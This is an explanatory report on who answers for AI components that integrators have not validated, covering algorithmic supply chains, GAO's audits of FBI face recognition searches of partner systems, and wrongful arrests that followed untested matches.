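# Who answers for an AI component the integrator has not validated

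## How organisations come to depend on models they have not tested

Many organisations now base products or decisions on artificial intelligence (AI) models that another organisation trained, runs and can change. They rent access to a model, buy software that contains one, or act on the output of another agency's system. Often they have not tested whether the model is accurate enough for the job. When an output is wrong, it can be hard to determine who should have caught the error, and even harder to determine who was able to catch it.

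Suppose a furniture shop buys a support chatbot for its website from a small software firm. The firm rents a language model from a large developer instead of training its own, and the developer runs the model on a cloud company's machines. The chatbot's reply gives a shopper ninety days to return a sofa, although the shop allows only thirty.

| Party | What it can see | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
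| Shopper | The reply on the screen | The question |
| Furniture shop | Its returns policy, the chat logs, the complaints | Whether to run the chatbot, and which questions go to staff instead |
| Software firm | The text it sends to the model and the text that comes back | The choice of model, and the instructions and shop documents that go with each question |
| Model developer | How it trained and tested the model, but little about what each customer does with it | The model, its updates, the terms of use |
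| Cloud company | The load on its machines | Whether the model stays online |

The shop is invented, but its position is common. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) mentions exam-proctoring software for universities that repackages Amazon's face recognition service, and copywriting software that repackages OpenAI's text model GPT-3.

An *integrator* is an organisation that builds another party's AI component into its own product, service or decision process. The *supplier* is the organisation that provides the component, whether a company, a laboratory or a public agency. The *component* is a model, or a service that returns a model's output, used as part of a larger system. An organisation can hold both roles. For example, a software firm that builds a rented model into a chatbot is an integrator, and it becomes a supplier when it sells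 the chatbot.

Most commercial integrators reach the model through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send inputs to the supplier's model and receive outputs without the customer getting a copy of the model. Suppliers usually charge per call, offer smaller customers a standard contract, and check little or nothing about who the customers are or what they intend. Public agencies sometimes use a *federated network* instead, in which each member runs its own system and answers queries from the others. The FBI searches partner agencies' face recognition systems this way.

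*Validation* means gathering evidence that a component is accurate and reliable enough for an organisation's particular use of it. A developer may have tested its model thoroughly on general questions and still not know how well it reports one shop's returns policy. Good results for separate parts also don't guarantee a good result for the whole. Cobbe and colleagues point out that statistical guarantees for single components may fail when the components are combined, and that the people who evaluated each part may have had different threats in mind.

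### Duties to act, to explain and to pay

Saying that the shop is responsible for its chatbot can mean at least three things. *Responsibility*, in the narrow sense, is a duty to act, such as by testing the chatbot before launch or repairing it. *Accountability* is a duty to explain and face consequences. Cobbe and colleagues treat it as a relation in which an actor explains its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, which weighs the explanation and may impose a penalty or require a change. *Liability* is a duty to pay for the harm.

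People often confuse these three duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people frequently conflate responsibility with liability, and that they overlook a lot when they ask only who must compensate whom. In the sofa case, the duties could easily fall on three different parties. The software firm may have promised in its contract to test the chatbot, the shop may have to explain the error to a consumer regulator, and an insurer may cover the refund.

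Writers on AI supply chains also use "responsible" in a fourth, causal sense, for whoever makes or controls some part of the system. Much of the trouble arises when these are not the people who have a duty to answer for it. An accountability gap exists when nobody who has the duty to check a component can do so, or when the duty falls on nobody who could. Cobbe and colleagues found both problems in the draft of the EU's AI Act that was current when they wrote. A customer that used an AI service for a purpose its provider had not intended would have taken on the legal requirements for training and testing with no means of meeting them, while the company that built and controlled the model would have had no obligations. They expected some customers to respond by pretending to comply.

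### Four reasons for not validating

An integrator that says it "cannot" validate a component may have no access to the model, no authority to make the supplier answer questions or fix a fault, or not enough skill or money. It may also not have tried. Brown (2023) warns in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that some small businesses will lack the "power, access or capability" to deal with every risk in what they sell, which roughly covers the first three reasons.

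Although the shop cannot inspect the developer's model, it can carry out a modest validation for this use by having a member of staff type two hundred questions about returns into the chatbot and compare the replies with the policy. The shop cannot find out from outside why a reply went wrong, or rule out errors on questions that nobody thought to ask. The result can also become outdated, because suppliers update their models regularly and customers may not notice the change or be able to repeat the test.

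An integrator might have access to full technical documentation and still lack the authority to get a fault repaired. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the weak position of most API customers to unequal dependence. A large provider depends little on any one of its many customers, while a customer may have built its whole product around that provider. The provider can therefore set the terms and change or withdraw the service.

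A lack of skill or money is the more familiar constraint on testing. Brown describes a company that queries a model through a limited API and may understand the system in outline, but lacks the specialists to monitor its risks or correct errors in the underlying model. Such a company could pay an outside auditor to test the model, but that would not help an integrator that lacks the authority to have it tested.

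An integrator that says it "cannot" test a model, but has never tried, is making an excuse. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that ignorance excuses only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. A critic need not show that an executive should have foreseen the exact mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were probable. Wrong answers about shop policy are a probable fault in a chatbot, so if a shop never asked its own chatbot about returns, the fact that the model belongs to somebody else does little to excuse it.

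Better disclosure by suppliers would remove only some of this ignorance. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a regulated firm may not know of risks that arose further up its supply chain. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial confidentiality. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from the interaction of several firms' technologies and appear only once the system is in use. A duty to disclose would address the first problem, but a supplier cannot disclose a risk it has not noticed, and an interaction fault will show up, if at all, when somebody tests the assembled product.

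### Many hands

The underlying problem, known as *many hands*, is older than AI. Thompson (1980) described it in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the idea to computing, where groups and organisations write most programs and often include parts that others wrote. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) recounts the four barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum identified: many hands, dismissing faults as inevitable "bugs", blaming the computer, and software companies claiming ownership of a product while disclaiming liability for it.

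Thompson thinks the problem defeats fewer attempts to assign responsibility than people suppose. For example, Thompson rejects the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" because accepting it would leave nobody responsible. The software firm could use it to defend its choice of model, since a rival would gladly have sold the shop the same thing, but the rival and every other firm in the market could use it too.

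Although the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, one of Thompson's cases, involved BP, Halliburton and Transocean, a US commission traced its immediate causes to identifiable mistakes. For example, Halliburton used a cementing procedure with known flaws, and Transocean, which operated the rig, skipped a certification that might have caught defects. Several agencies shared oversight, but none had overall authority. Thompson proposes giving named people the job of overseeing how an organisation works, and making sure they have both independence and knowledge. The proposal responds to a pattern that recurs in AI, in which the people who knew of a defect often lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power did not know about it, though they usually should have.

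*No One to Blame* (2026) is gloomier about AI. It sorts the obstacles to accountability into nine categories, each a condition under which accountability cannot be achieved, and the obstacles include gaps between organisations in a supply chain. "Cannot" seems too strong as a general claim, given how much the oil spill commission established. Still, an AI supply chain may leave investigators less evidence than a wrecked rig, because the developer may have replaced the model by the time anyone asks about the sofa. Brown reports research that ranks a saved copy of the system, as it stood when the harm occurred, above every other accountability mechanism for AI.

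### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues argue that organisations now assemble software products from services that each supplier continues to run and control after the sale. In the 1990s, a vendor might include other people's code in its product, but it shipped a finished product. They call the new arrangement an algorithmic supply chain, in which several actors linked by flows of data together produce an outcome that none of them may have planned. The chain can differ from one use to the next. For instance, the software may send an image from a video to a second company's service for identification only if the first service detects a face.

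Each actor in such a chain generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but may know nothing beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call the point where this knowledge ends the *accountability horizon*. For the furniture shop, it is probably at the model developer or just before it.

The horizon is especially damaging to risk assessment, on which much AI regulation relies. A sound assessment requires knowing both how the model was made and what people will use it for. Developers cannot anticipate how thousands of customers will use a model, and those customers cannot see how it was trained or tested. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no actor will know or control enough of both the model's development and its use to assess the risks reliably. Customers also inherit the model's faults. If a face recognition service performs poorly on some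 demographic group, so will every application that relies on it, and the firms downstream may learn of the weakness only when something odd happens.

A paper reviewed in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, argues that a single organisation will sometimes be the right one to hold to account, but that finding it has become much less straightforward. The reviewer went further, concluding that it may be impossible to identify which entity, or combination of entities, caused a given output. Part of the difficulty is poor record-keeping, which organisations could fix. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) argues that few standards and thin records along the chain create a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another.

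### How engineers see their part

Cobbe and colleagues reason from how the industry is organised, while *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) draws on interviews with 27 people who build AI. The interviewees worked at eight companies, three universities and six open source projects. They consistently acknowledged the harms their systems might cause, but regarded dealing with them as someone else's job, almost always someone outside their own team.

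Who participants held responsible depended on their own place in the supply chain. One participant near the top compared the work to making equipment that makes pipe, which a buyer then uses for gun barrels. An engineer in the middle had assembled translation demonstrations from open source parts. He or she did not take full responsibility for the framework, because others had written it, or any responsibility for bias in the translations, because "the final responsibility" lay with the client who deployed the service. People close to deployment also had reasons to see responsibility as lying elsewhere. A technical lead at a virtual reality company with defence customers was glad that programme managers were between the engineers and the users, and was uneasy that the product depended on a Facebook platform the company did not trust.

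Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to *modularity*, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that a programmer can use one without knowing how it works inside. Modularity has been normal practice since the 1970s and has benefits. It also makes not knowing about the neighbouring part look like good workmanship, so checking can be left undone without anyone deciding to skip it. One participant said that nobody had set aside time in the working week for questions about other parts.

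The study interviewed 27 people, some of them found through the researchers' existing contacts, so it cannot show how common these attitudes are. Its questions were also more about harm in general than about the accuracy of bought-in parts. Two participants gave evidence against the engineers' account, describing employers that had cancelled contracts over a customer's conduct or other ethical concerns. Suppliers can evidently find out what a customer is doing, and act on it, when their reputation is at stake.

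### The size of the network

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues made the largest attempt so far to chart who supplies whom. They started with 36 developers of large models and ran Google searches on each, month by month, from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract every relationship between two organisations from the resulting documents, which numbered more than 13,000. The full map has about 9,700 actors. After they dropped those that appear only once or twice and applied some other filters, 4,520 actors and 37,472 links remained.

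Some entries show companies getting access to a developer's models through another company. IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one, and ByteDance has accessed OpenAI's models through a licence with Microsoft's cloud service. Among the 1,204 companies with ties concerning models, the best-connected tenth account for about 85% of all relationships, so a fault at one of them could affect many integrators. This figure measures the number of relationships, not money or usage.

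The researchers checked 50 relationships at random against the original pages. Forty-five were right in every detail they examined, four could not be checked, and one had the wrong status. This suggests that the map's entries are mostly accurate, but the check did not look for missing relationships. The searches were in English, ran from a San Francisco location and covered only public documents, so private deals are missing and coverage is densest around the big developers. About 80% of the relationships in the filtered map rest on a single document. The furniture shop would appear only if somebody had written publicly about its chatbot, and the entry would record who supplied the model but not whether the shop had tested it.

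## The FBI's searches of face recognition systems run by other agencies

The FBI supplies face recognition to other police forces and also relies on systems it does not run. Its own system, the Next Generation Identification-Interstate Photo System (NGI-IPS), held about 30 million photos in 2015, most of them mugshots. An FBI unit, Facial Analysis, Comparison, and Evaluation (FACE) Services, searches NGI-IPS for the bureau's agents. It can also search, or request searches of, systems that belong to states and to the Departments of State and Defense. In those cases the FBI is the integrator, and the agency that runs the system, such as a state's driver licensing agency, is the supplier.

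The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined these searches in 2016. Its findings led to a three-year dispute with the Justice Department, the FBI's parent department, over whether the FBI had to check systems it did not own.

### One search, step by step

GAO's *Face Recognition Technology* (2016) describes how the FBI handles a *probe photo*, such as a bank camera's picture of an unknown robber. An agent sends the photo to FACE Services with a form that names the outside systems to search. A specialist searches NGI-IPS, then asks a state, for example, to search its driver's licence photos.

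The state's software extracts features from the face and compares them with those of every photo in its database. It scores each photo for similarity and puts the highest-scoring ones in a ranked *candidate list*. Vendors differ in how they extract features and decide what counts as a likely match, so accuracy varies between systems.

The state sends its results to the FBI, where a specialist compares the faces by eye and sends the agent the best one or two, or none if none appears to match. The request form warns the agent that a photo is an investigative lead, not a positive identification.

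Partners differed in how much they did before replying. In 2016 the arrangements were as follows.

| System | Photos | Who reviews the results before the FBI sees them | Photos returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI's NGI-IPS | Mainly mugshots | Nobody | 2 to 50, as the user chooses |
| State Department, visas | Visa applicants | Nobody | Up to 88 |
| State Department, passports (pilot) | US passport applicants | State Department staff | Up to 3 |
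| Defense Department | People detained by US forces abroad, among others | Two examiners, who must agree | 1, if there is a match |
| 16 states | Driver's licences, plus criminal photos in four states | Staff in some states, nobody in others | 1 to 50, depending on the state |

Goodwin (2019), in *Face Recognition Technology*, GAO's testimony to a House committee, reported that FACE Services could reach 21 states and over 641 million photos, up from 16 states and about 412 million photos at the end of 2015. Between August 2011 and April 2019, the unit received 153,636 probe photos and made 390,186 searches, about two and a half per photo. The search total includes searches of the FBI's own system.

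### What the FBI knew about accuracy

GAO judged accuracy by two measures. The *detection rate* is how often a search returns the right person when that person is in the database, and the *false positive rate* is how often a search wrongly returns a person as a match. Setting a system to return more faces usually raises both, so a high detection rate means little without the false positive rate.

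The FBI had tested its own system, though not thoroughly. It required a detection rate of 85%, and in a test on 926,000 photos, the right person appeared in a list of 50 candidates 86% of the time. The FBI did not test shorter lists, although the default length was 20. The working database was also more than thirty times the size of the test set, and larger databases contain more lookalikes, which can make searches less accurate.

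The FBI had no accuracy figures for its partners' systems. GAO found that the FBI had set no accuracy requirements for these systems and had not assessed them before agreeing to use them. Officials in Michigan and Texas said the FBI had never asked how accurate their systems were, and the FBI confirmed this.

FBI officials told GAO that partner agencies were responsible for their own systems, were best placed to evaluate them and had their own reasons to want them to be accurate. But states generally use face recognition to stop people from getting a licence under a false name, and a system good enough for that may not be adequate for finding a robber. A licensing office can also take a clear, front-facing photo, while the FBI may have only a frame from a security camera.

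The officials also pointed out that only a few companies sold the technology, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, regularly tested their products. In NIST's 2014 tests, however, error rates ranged from a few percent to more than fifty percent across products, and older versions did worse than newer ones. One state official told GAO that the state had updated its software once in seven years and that its searches had noticeably improved as a result. The FBI therefore could not determine how well a state's system worked just by knowing which company the state bought from.

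GAO cited the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) as a counterexample, because it had assessed the accuracy of passenger data from airlines before matching names against watch lists. The comparison is imperfect, since TSA regulates airlines but the FBI does not regulate state licensing offices.

### Whether the FBI had the authority

GAO recommended that the FBI determine whether each partner's system was accurate enough for the FBI's use, and whether to use its results in investigations. The Justice Department refused, arguing that the FBI has no authority to set or enforce accuracy standards for other agencies' technology.

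GAO agreed that the FBI "cannot and should not" set such standards, and had not asked it to. It wanted the FBI to judge the results it was using, which requires authority only over the FBI's own conduct. GAO argued mainly that the FBI had made its partners' systems "a component of its routine operations" and was therefore responsible for ensuring that they served its mission. On this view, an agency that uses a component for a purpose is responsible for whether it is fit for that purpose, whoever owns it. GAO drew this principle from federal internal control standards, which require agencies to design their operations to meet their goals.

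The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an advocacy group, later reported this exchange as a disagreement about the FBI's authority, with GAO holding the FBI responsible for ensuring that outside systems are accurate. GAO actually took the narrower and more defensible position that a state may run a poor system, but the FBI should find out whether it is poor before relying on it.

A duty to find out is only fair if there is a way to do so. GAO suggested some modest methods, such as looking at NIST's results, asking how partners had decided their systems were good enough for their own purposes, or reviewing any accuracy tests partners had run. None of these required access to a partner's software.

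The FBI later claimed more broadly, in its 2019 filing *FACE Emergency Request Supporting Statement (Revised)*, that it has no authority even to test the accuracy of outside systems. The filing cites no law for this. The FBI may send a state thousands of photos of unknown people, so it is hard to see why it could not include some photos of people it had already identified. Even if every test were forbidden, the FBI could still stop searching a system whose owner offered no evidence of accuracy.

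### Whether manual review is enough

The department next argued that people check the results. In the FBI's testimony at the same House hearing, *Statement of Kimberly J. Del Greco*, Del Greco (2019) said that trained FBI examiners review every result, including those from partners, and that agents must then investigate further before anyone acts.

GAO accepted that specialist review helps when a system returns many wrong faces, but a specialist cannot pick out the right face if the system fails to return it.

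To see how large this effect can be, suppose that FACE Services makes 1,000 searches of a partner's system, each for a different suspect, and that 40% of the suspects have one photo in the database. Each search returns 50 faces. The first column of figures uses the 86% detection rate from the FBI's test of its own system, because no partner's rate is available. The second uses a hypothetical rate of 60%.

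| | 86% detection | 60% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects with a photo in the database | 400 | 400 |
| Lists that include the right person | 344 | 240 |
| Suspects in the database whom the search misses | 56 | 160 |
| Lists without the right person | 656 | 760 |
| Wrong faces among the 50,000 returned | 49,656 | 49,760 |

Even at 86%, the right person accounts for under 1% of the faces returned. At 60%, the search misses nearly three times as many suspects but returns only 104 more wrong faces, an increase of about 0.2%. The specialists would have the same amount of work and see nearly the same proportion of wrong faces. They would be unlikely to notice from the lists alone that one partner's system was much worse than another's, especially since they would not know how many of the suspects were in the database.

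When no face on a list looks right, an investigator may conclude that the suspect is not in the database. That conclusion is wrong in 56 of 656 cases (about 9%) if the detection rate is 86%, and in 160 of 760 (21%) if the rate is 60%.

Poor detection can also increase the share of leads that are wrong, which GAO did not mention in its reply. Suppose that specialists always recognise the right person when that person is on the list, but pick a lookalike from 5% of the lists without the right person. At 86% detection, agents would receive 344 correct leads and about 33 wrong ones, so about 9% would be wrong. At 60%, they would receive 240 correct leads and 38 wrong ones, so about 14% would be wrong. The 5% is an assumption, because GAO focused on the automated part of the process and did not measure how often specialists choose the wrong face.

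The 86% figure is also old. Del Greco reported that the FBI had chosen a new algorithm for its own system, one that in NIST's 2018 tests ranked the right person first 99.12% of the time and among the top 50 candidates 99.72% of the time. Better software makes it more important to know which version a partner runs, because the gap in accuracy between a state with the new algorithm and a neighbour with a ten-year-old one could be wider than in the example.

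### Whether every database is worth searching

The department also maintained that searching every available database is worthwhile, whatever its accuracy. FBI officials reasoned that an occasional good lead from an inaccurate system justifies the effort of looking through lists that contain no useful candidates.

This is a reasonable argument if only the specialists' time is at stake. GAO did not dispute that partners' systems could help investigations, but it objected that the FBI was signing agreements on the assumption that they would. Without an assessment, nobody could tell whether the searches were worth the public money spent on them, or whether they were needlessly identifying innocent people as leads. Most of the photos in partners' systems come from applications for licences, passports and visas, so many of the people at risk of a mistaken match have never had contact with the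 police.

The share of searches that led FACE Services to send an agent a photo appears to have varied widely between systems, according to figures GAO compiled from FBI records. Between August 2011 and December 2015, it was about 5% for NGI-IPS, about 4% for the State Department's visa photos, and 0.6% (about 210 of 36,420 searches) for the 16 states together.

Several things could explain the states' low figure. Agents may often have searched states where the suspect had never held a licence, specialists may have been stricter with licence photos, and the states' software may have missed people whose photos were in their databases. The FBI could not distinguish between these explanations without knowing the states' detection rates. The 210 includes all leads sent, whether or not they turned out to show the right person.

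### Whether a lead can be a false positive

In its comments on the audit, the Justice Department also argued that NGI-IPS could not produce false positives, because the system returns a gallery of likely candidates for investigators to examine and does not identify anyone. GAO disagreed, citing NIST and the National Science and Technology Council, which both consider the detection rate and the false positive rate necessary for assessing a face recognition system.

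The department had a reasonable argument about lists of fixed length. NGI-IPS always returns as many photos as the user requests, even if none is a close match. A search for someone who is not in the database therefore returns only wrong faces, however good the software is, and counting such searches as errors would give every system of this type an error rate of 100%. The rate is more informative for a system like the Defense Department's, which discards photos below a set score and can return nothing.

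The FBI's original requirements for NGI-IPS included a false positive rate of 20%. Officials told GAO that the system was built to meet a specific rate, but that nobody had tested whether it did. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that no such rate exists.

Calling a result a lead also does not protect the person in the photo. EFF argued at a 2012 Senate hearing that police could bring in any of the innocent people on a candidate list for questioning, and that a match can leave a defendant having to show that he or she is not the person in the picture. The error rate that matters to the people affected is how often an agent receives a photo of the wrong person. That rate depends on both the software and the specialist, so testing the software alone would not measure it.

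The dispute ended closer to the department's position than to GAO's. In 2016, GAO reworded its recommendation to ask the FBI to identify the false positive rate used in its detection tests. According to GAO's web page tracking the recommendations in *FACE Recognition Technology* (2016), a federally funded research centre tested NGI-IPS in 2017 and found that it met the required detection rate for every list length from 2 to 50. The centre did not specifically measure how often searches returned wrong matches. GAO closed the recommendation anyway, noting that FBI specialists review all the images returned.

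### A survey instead of a test

The recommendation about partners' systems stayed open until 2019. At the House hearing on 4 June that year, members complained that the FBI had not done enough about it. Ten days later the FBI (2019) asked the White House budget office for emergency approval to send its partners a questionnaire, so that it would have answers for another hearing it expected in July.

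FBI's *External Repository Survey* (2019) has ten questions. Five are about the software:

- which algorithm and version the partner uses;
- whether searches return a fixed number of candidates or only those above a set score;
- whether anybody tested the algorithm against defined requirements before the partner bought it;
- what the results were;
- whether a federal grant paid for it.

The other five ask about topics such as staff training and how the partner measures success. The survey does not ask partners to run a new test or search for photos supplied by the FBI.

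The FBI planned on 22 respondents to the survey and estimated that each would need eight hours to gather the information and reply. It put the cost to the federal government at $385.36, one employee's pay for eight hours. The FBI described the survey as "merely the first step" in evaluating whether partners' systems were accurate enough.

By August 2019, 13 of the 21 state partners and the Defense Department had replied to the FBI's questions. FBI officials told GAO that none of the states' answers raised concerns about accuracy. GAO, which had reviewed the questions beforehand, closed the recommendation as implemented and concluded that the FBI now had more assurance about its partners' data.

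If a state names its algorithm and version in a survey like this, the FBI can look up how that version did in NIST's tests. The FBI can also identify partners with obsolete software or no test results. GAO had suggested roughly this in 2016, so it kept to its own standard when it accepted a survey as a method.

The partners' survey answers cannot show how well their systems find the people the FBI is looking for. The questions cover tests done before purchase, possibly years earlier and on a smaller database. A state may have written its requirements for detecting licence fraud, and its test photos may be much clearer than the FBI's probe photos. The answers are also self-reported, and the survey gives no detection rate below which the FBI would stop using a system.

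The response rate is a more basic problem. The recommendation covered *each* external system, but eight of the 21 states had not replied when the FBI reported its results, so the survey could provide no assurance about them. Two months earlier, Goodwin had rejected similar reasoning about NGI-IPS. The FBI had sent that system's users a paper on search accuracy, received no formal responses and concluded that the system was meeting their needs.

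### Agencies that did not know which systems they used

FACE Services had written agreements with its partners and a record of its searches. Other federal agencies often had no list of the systems their staff were using. GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) reports on a survey of 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Fourteen used face recognition in criminal investigations, and all 14 used systems that belonged to states, local police, companies or other non-federal bodies. Only one of the 14 knew which non-federal systems its employees were using.

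The one agency that did know was Immigration and Customs Enforcement, as Goodwin explained in an interview for Marketplace's *Not even the government knows the full extent* (2021). The FBI was among the 13 that did not. FACE Services had agreements with its state partners, so the FBI presumably lacked information about what its other employees were doing.

Another agency told GAO that its employees did not use non-federal systems, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches on one such system. Yet another agency had to ask its field staff, who answered from memory, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. That agency's officials could not promise that the answers were complete.

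Some of this use had never gone through a purchasing process, where somebody might have asked about accuracy. GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* notes that ten agencies had used commercial services on free trials. In one case, the US Park Police asked a state agency to help identify a dead person, and the state agency ran the search on its own free trial with a company. The Park Police were relying on that company's system without having any agreement with the company.

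GAO asked each of the 13 agencies to track which non-federal systems its staff used and then to assess the risks, including inaccurate results. By March 2026, GAO had closed 21 of the 26 recommendations, 17 as implemented and four because the agency no longer used such systems.

| Agency | Track the systems staff use | Assess their risks |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) | Open, partly addressed | Open |
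| Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) | Open, partly addressed | Open |
| FBI | Implemented | Implemented |
| Marshals Service | Implemented | Implemented |
| Customs and Border Protection | Implemented | Implemented |
| Secret Service | Implemented | Implemented |
| Fish and Wildlife Service | Implemented | No longer valid |
| Park Police | Implemented | No longer valid |
| Bureau of Diplomatic Security | Implemented | Open |
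| Food and Drug Administration, criminal investigations | Implemented | Implemented |
| Internal Revenue Service, criminal investigations | Implemented | No longer valid |
| Postal Inspection Service | Implemented | Implemented |
| Capitol Police | Implemented | No longer valid |

GAO accepted largely privacy assessments and similar documents as evidence, so "Implemented" in the last column does not mean that an agency tested anything. The Postal Inspection Service, for example, listed the risks and took steps such as encrypting the emails that carry photos, which protects privacy but does not affect whether a match is correct. The FBI provided its risk assessments, which covered several commercial systems, only in June 2025, four years after the recommendation.

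In December 2023, the Justice Department issued an interim policy requiring its agencies, including ATF and DEA, to track their use of face recognition. The department then put its final policy on hold. ATF did not draft its own rules, and DEA stopped drafting the ones it had begun. As of March 2026, almost five years after GAO's report, neither agency had assessed the accuracy or privacy risks of the outside systems its investigators used.

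## How an untested match is passed on and acted upon

Whoever runs a face recognition search knows, or can find out, which image was searched, which software compared it, how many faces came back and how they scored. When one police force passes a match to another, much of this information can be lost, and the receiving officers may get little more than a name. They then have to decide how far to trust the match without the facts they need.

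The result loses its *provenance*, the record of where it came from and what people and software did to it. GAO's audits of the FBI were mainly about whether an agency had tested the systems it used. Lost provenance is a separate problem, because an officer who misunderstands what a system searched can draw the wrong conclusion even if the system is accurate.

### A "93% match"

The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of Robert Dillon of Florida, describes one handover in unusual detail, but gives only his side of the case.

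In November 2023, a man tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. A local officer photographed the restaurant's surveillance footage on a computer screen with a phone. The investigator sent images of the suspect, probably the same photos, to nearby police forces. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had a search run and emailed back the result, which the investigator's notes record as a "93% match on facial features" to Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away.

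The ACLU alleges that the email left out how many candidates the search had returned, how the others had scored, how poor the image was, and that the result was only a lead. The investigator apparently asked about none of this and repeated the 93% figure in the application for an arrest warrant. Dillon spent a night in jail and months under prosecution before the case against him collapsed.

A "93% match" is a similarity score, which only measures how alike the software rates two images on its vendor's scale. An officer or a judge could easily mistake it for a 93% chance that Dillon was the man. The chance that a match is right also depends on how often the software gives lookalikes a high score, and on how likely the suspect is to be in the database at all.

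Suppose a system gives the right photo a score of at least 93 in 90% of searches when the suspect is in the database, and gives some lookalike such a score in 20% of searches when the suspect is not. If 300 of 1,000 suspects are in the database, the system will produce 270 correct matches at that level and 140 wrong ones, so about 66% will be right. If only 50 are in it, the system will produce 45 correct matches and 190 wrong ones, so about 19% will be right. The rates are invented, but the officer would see the same "93%" in both situations.

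When people lose track of where a match came from, one error can also look like two pieces of evidence. Police showed the restaurant's manager a photo lineup that included Dillon, and the manager picked him. The software had selected Dillon because he resembled the man in the footage, and police normally fill the rest of a lineup with people who resemble the suspect. A witness who remembers the real culprit will therefore tend to pick the same lookalike as the software. The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed face recognition searches, and in more than half of them a witness picked the wrongly matched person from a photo lineup.

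The ACLU of Florida's original *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) also named the sheriff of Pinellas County as a defendant, but the amended complaint does not. The sheriff's office runs a face recognition database that at least 196 agencies could search in 2022. The ACLU alleges that the office's training materials leave the decision about a match to the user and give no numeric threshold for image quality.

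### The arrest of Robert Williams

People who receive a match may ignore the warning sent with it. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop and held him for about thirty hours. Kashmir Hill, who reported the case in the *New York Times* that June, traced the match through five organisations.

Detroit police had a surveillance image of the thief, and the Michigan State Police ran it through face recognition software from DataWorks Plus, which builds other firms' algorithms into products for police. The algorithms came from NEC, a Japanese company, and Rank One Computing, a Colorado firm. The search led to Williams's driver's licence photo. The state police sent the photo to Detroit in a report, with a warning in capital letters that the match was not a positive identification and did not give probable cause for an arrest. Detroit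 police then put the photo in a lineup. The witness who picked Williams out worked for the shop's security contractor and had seen the thief only on video.

DataWorks was both an integrator in this chain and a supplier to the state police. Its general manager told Hill that the company tries out an algorithm by searching for low-quality images of people it knows are in the database. This is a sensible check, and the FBI could have made a similar one of its partners' systems. But the manager said the checks were not scientific and that DataWorks did not formally measure accuracy or bias. DataWorks therefore had no error rate of its own for the state police to pass on to Detroit.

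Federal tests of the algorithms could fill only part of this gap. A 2019 NIST study that covered products from both NEC and Rank One found that many algorithms falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Williams is Black, so the finding was relevant to him, but NIST had tested algorithms in a laboratory, not Michigan's installation on frames from shop cameras.

Williams sued, and the city settled in 2024. Detroit now forbids its officers to arrest anyone based only on a face recognition result and a subsequent photo lineup.

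### The search that led to Angela Lipps

The police who acted on the match in Angela Lipps's case were mistaken about which image had produced it. Lipps, a Tennessee woman, spent more than five months in jail over bank frauds in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited.

The police department in neighbouring West Fargo was investigating a similar case, in which a suspect had used a fake ID, and ran the photo on the ID through face recognition software. The department told CNN that it uses Clearview AI, whose database holds billions of photos copied from the internet (Sottile, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*). The software returned a potential suspect with features similar to Lipps's, and West Fargo police shared this result with Fargo's detectives.

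Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* that the detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also submitted surveillance photos of the suspect. WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence* reports that they also assumed the ID was the one a suspect had used in Fargo on 9 May.

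A surveillance photo shows the person who was in the bank, but the photo on a fake ID may show somebody else. The software could have matched the face on the ID correctly without helping to identify the person carrying it. Even a perfect score in NIST's tests would not have exposed the mistake, but a note saying "we searched only the ID photo" might have.

A Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media photos and driver's licence, and Lipps became a suspect, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). Lipps alleges in her lawsuit that she and the woman in the video differed in build, facial features and tattoos.

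Most of the dates below come from the police department's timeline, which Coen (2026) published in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late April to early May | Bank frauds take place in Fargo |
| 2 June | Fargo police send their investigation to the State's Attorney |
| 1 July | The State's Attorney charges Lipps, and a judge issues a warrant |
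| 14 July | Officers arrest Lipps in Tennessee |
| 30 October | The county jail in Fargo books her in |
| 5 December | Fargo police learn that she is in custody, by their account |
| 12 December | Her lawyer tells the State's Attorney about evidence that may clear her |
| 19 December | A Fargo detective and the State's Attorney interview her |
| 24 December | She leaves jail after the dismissal of the charges |

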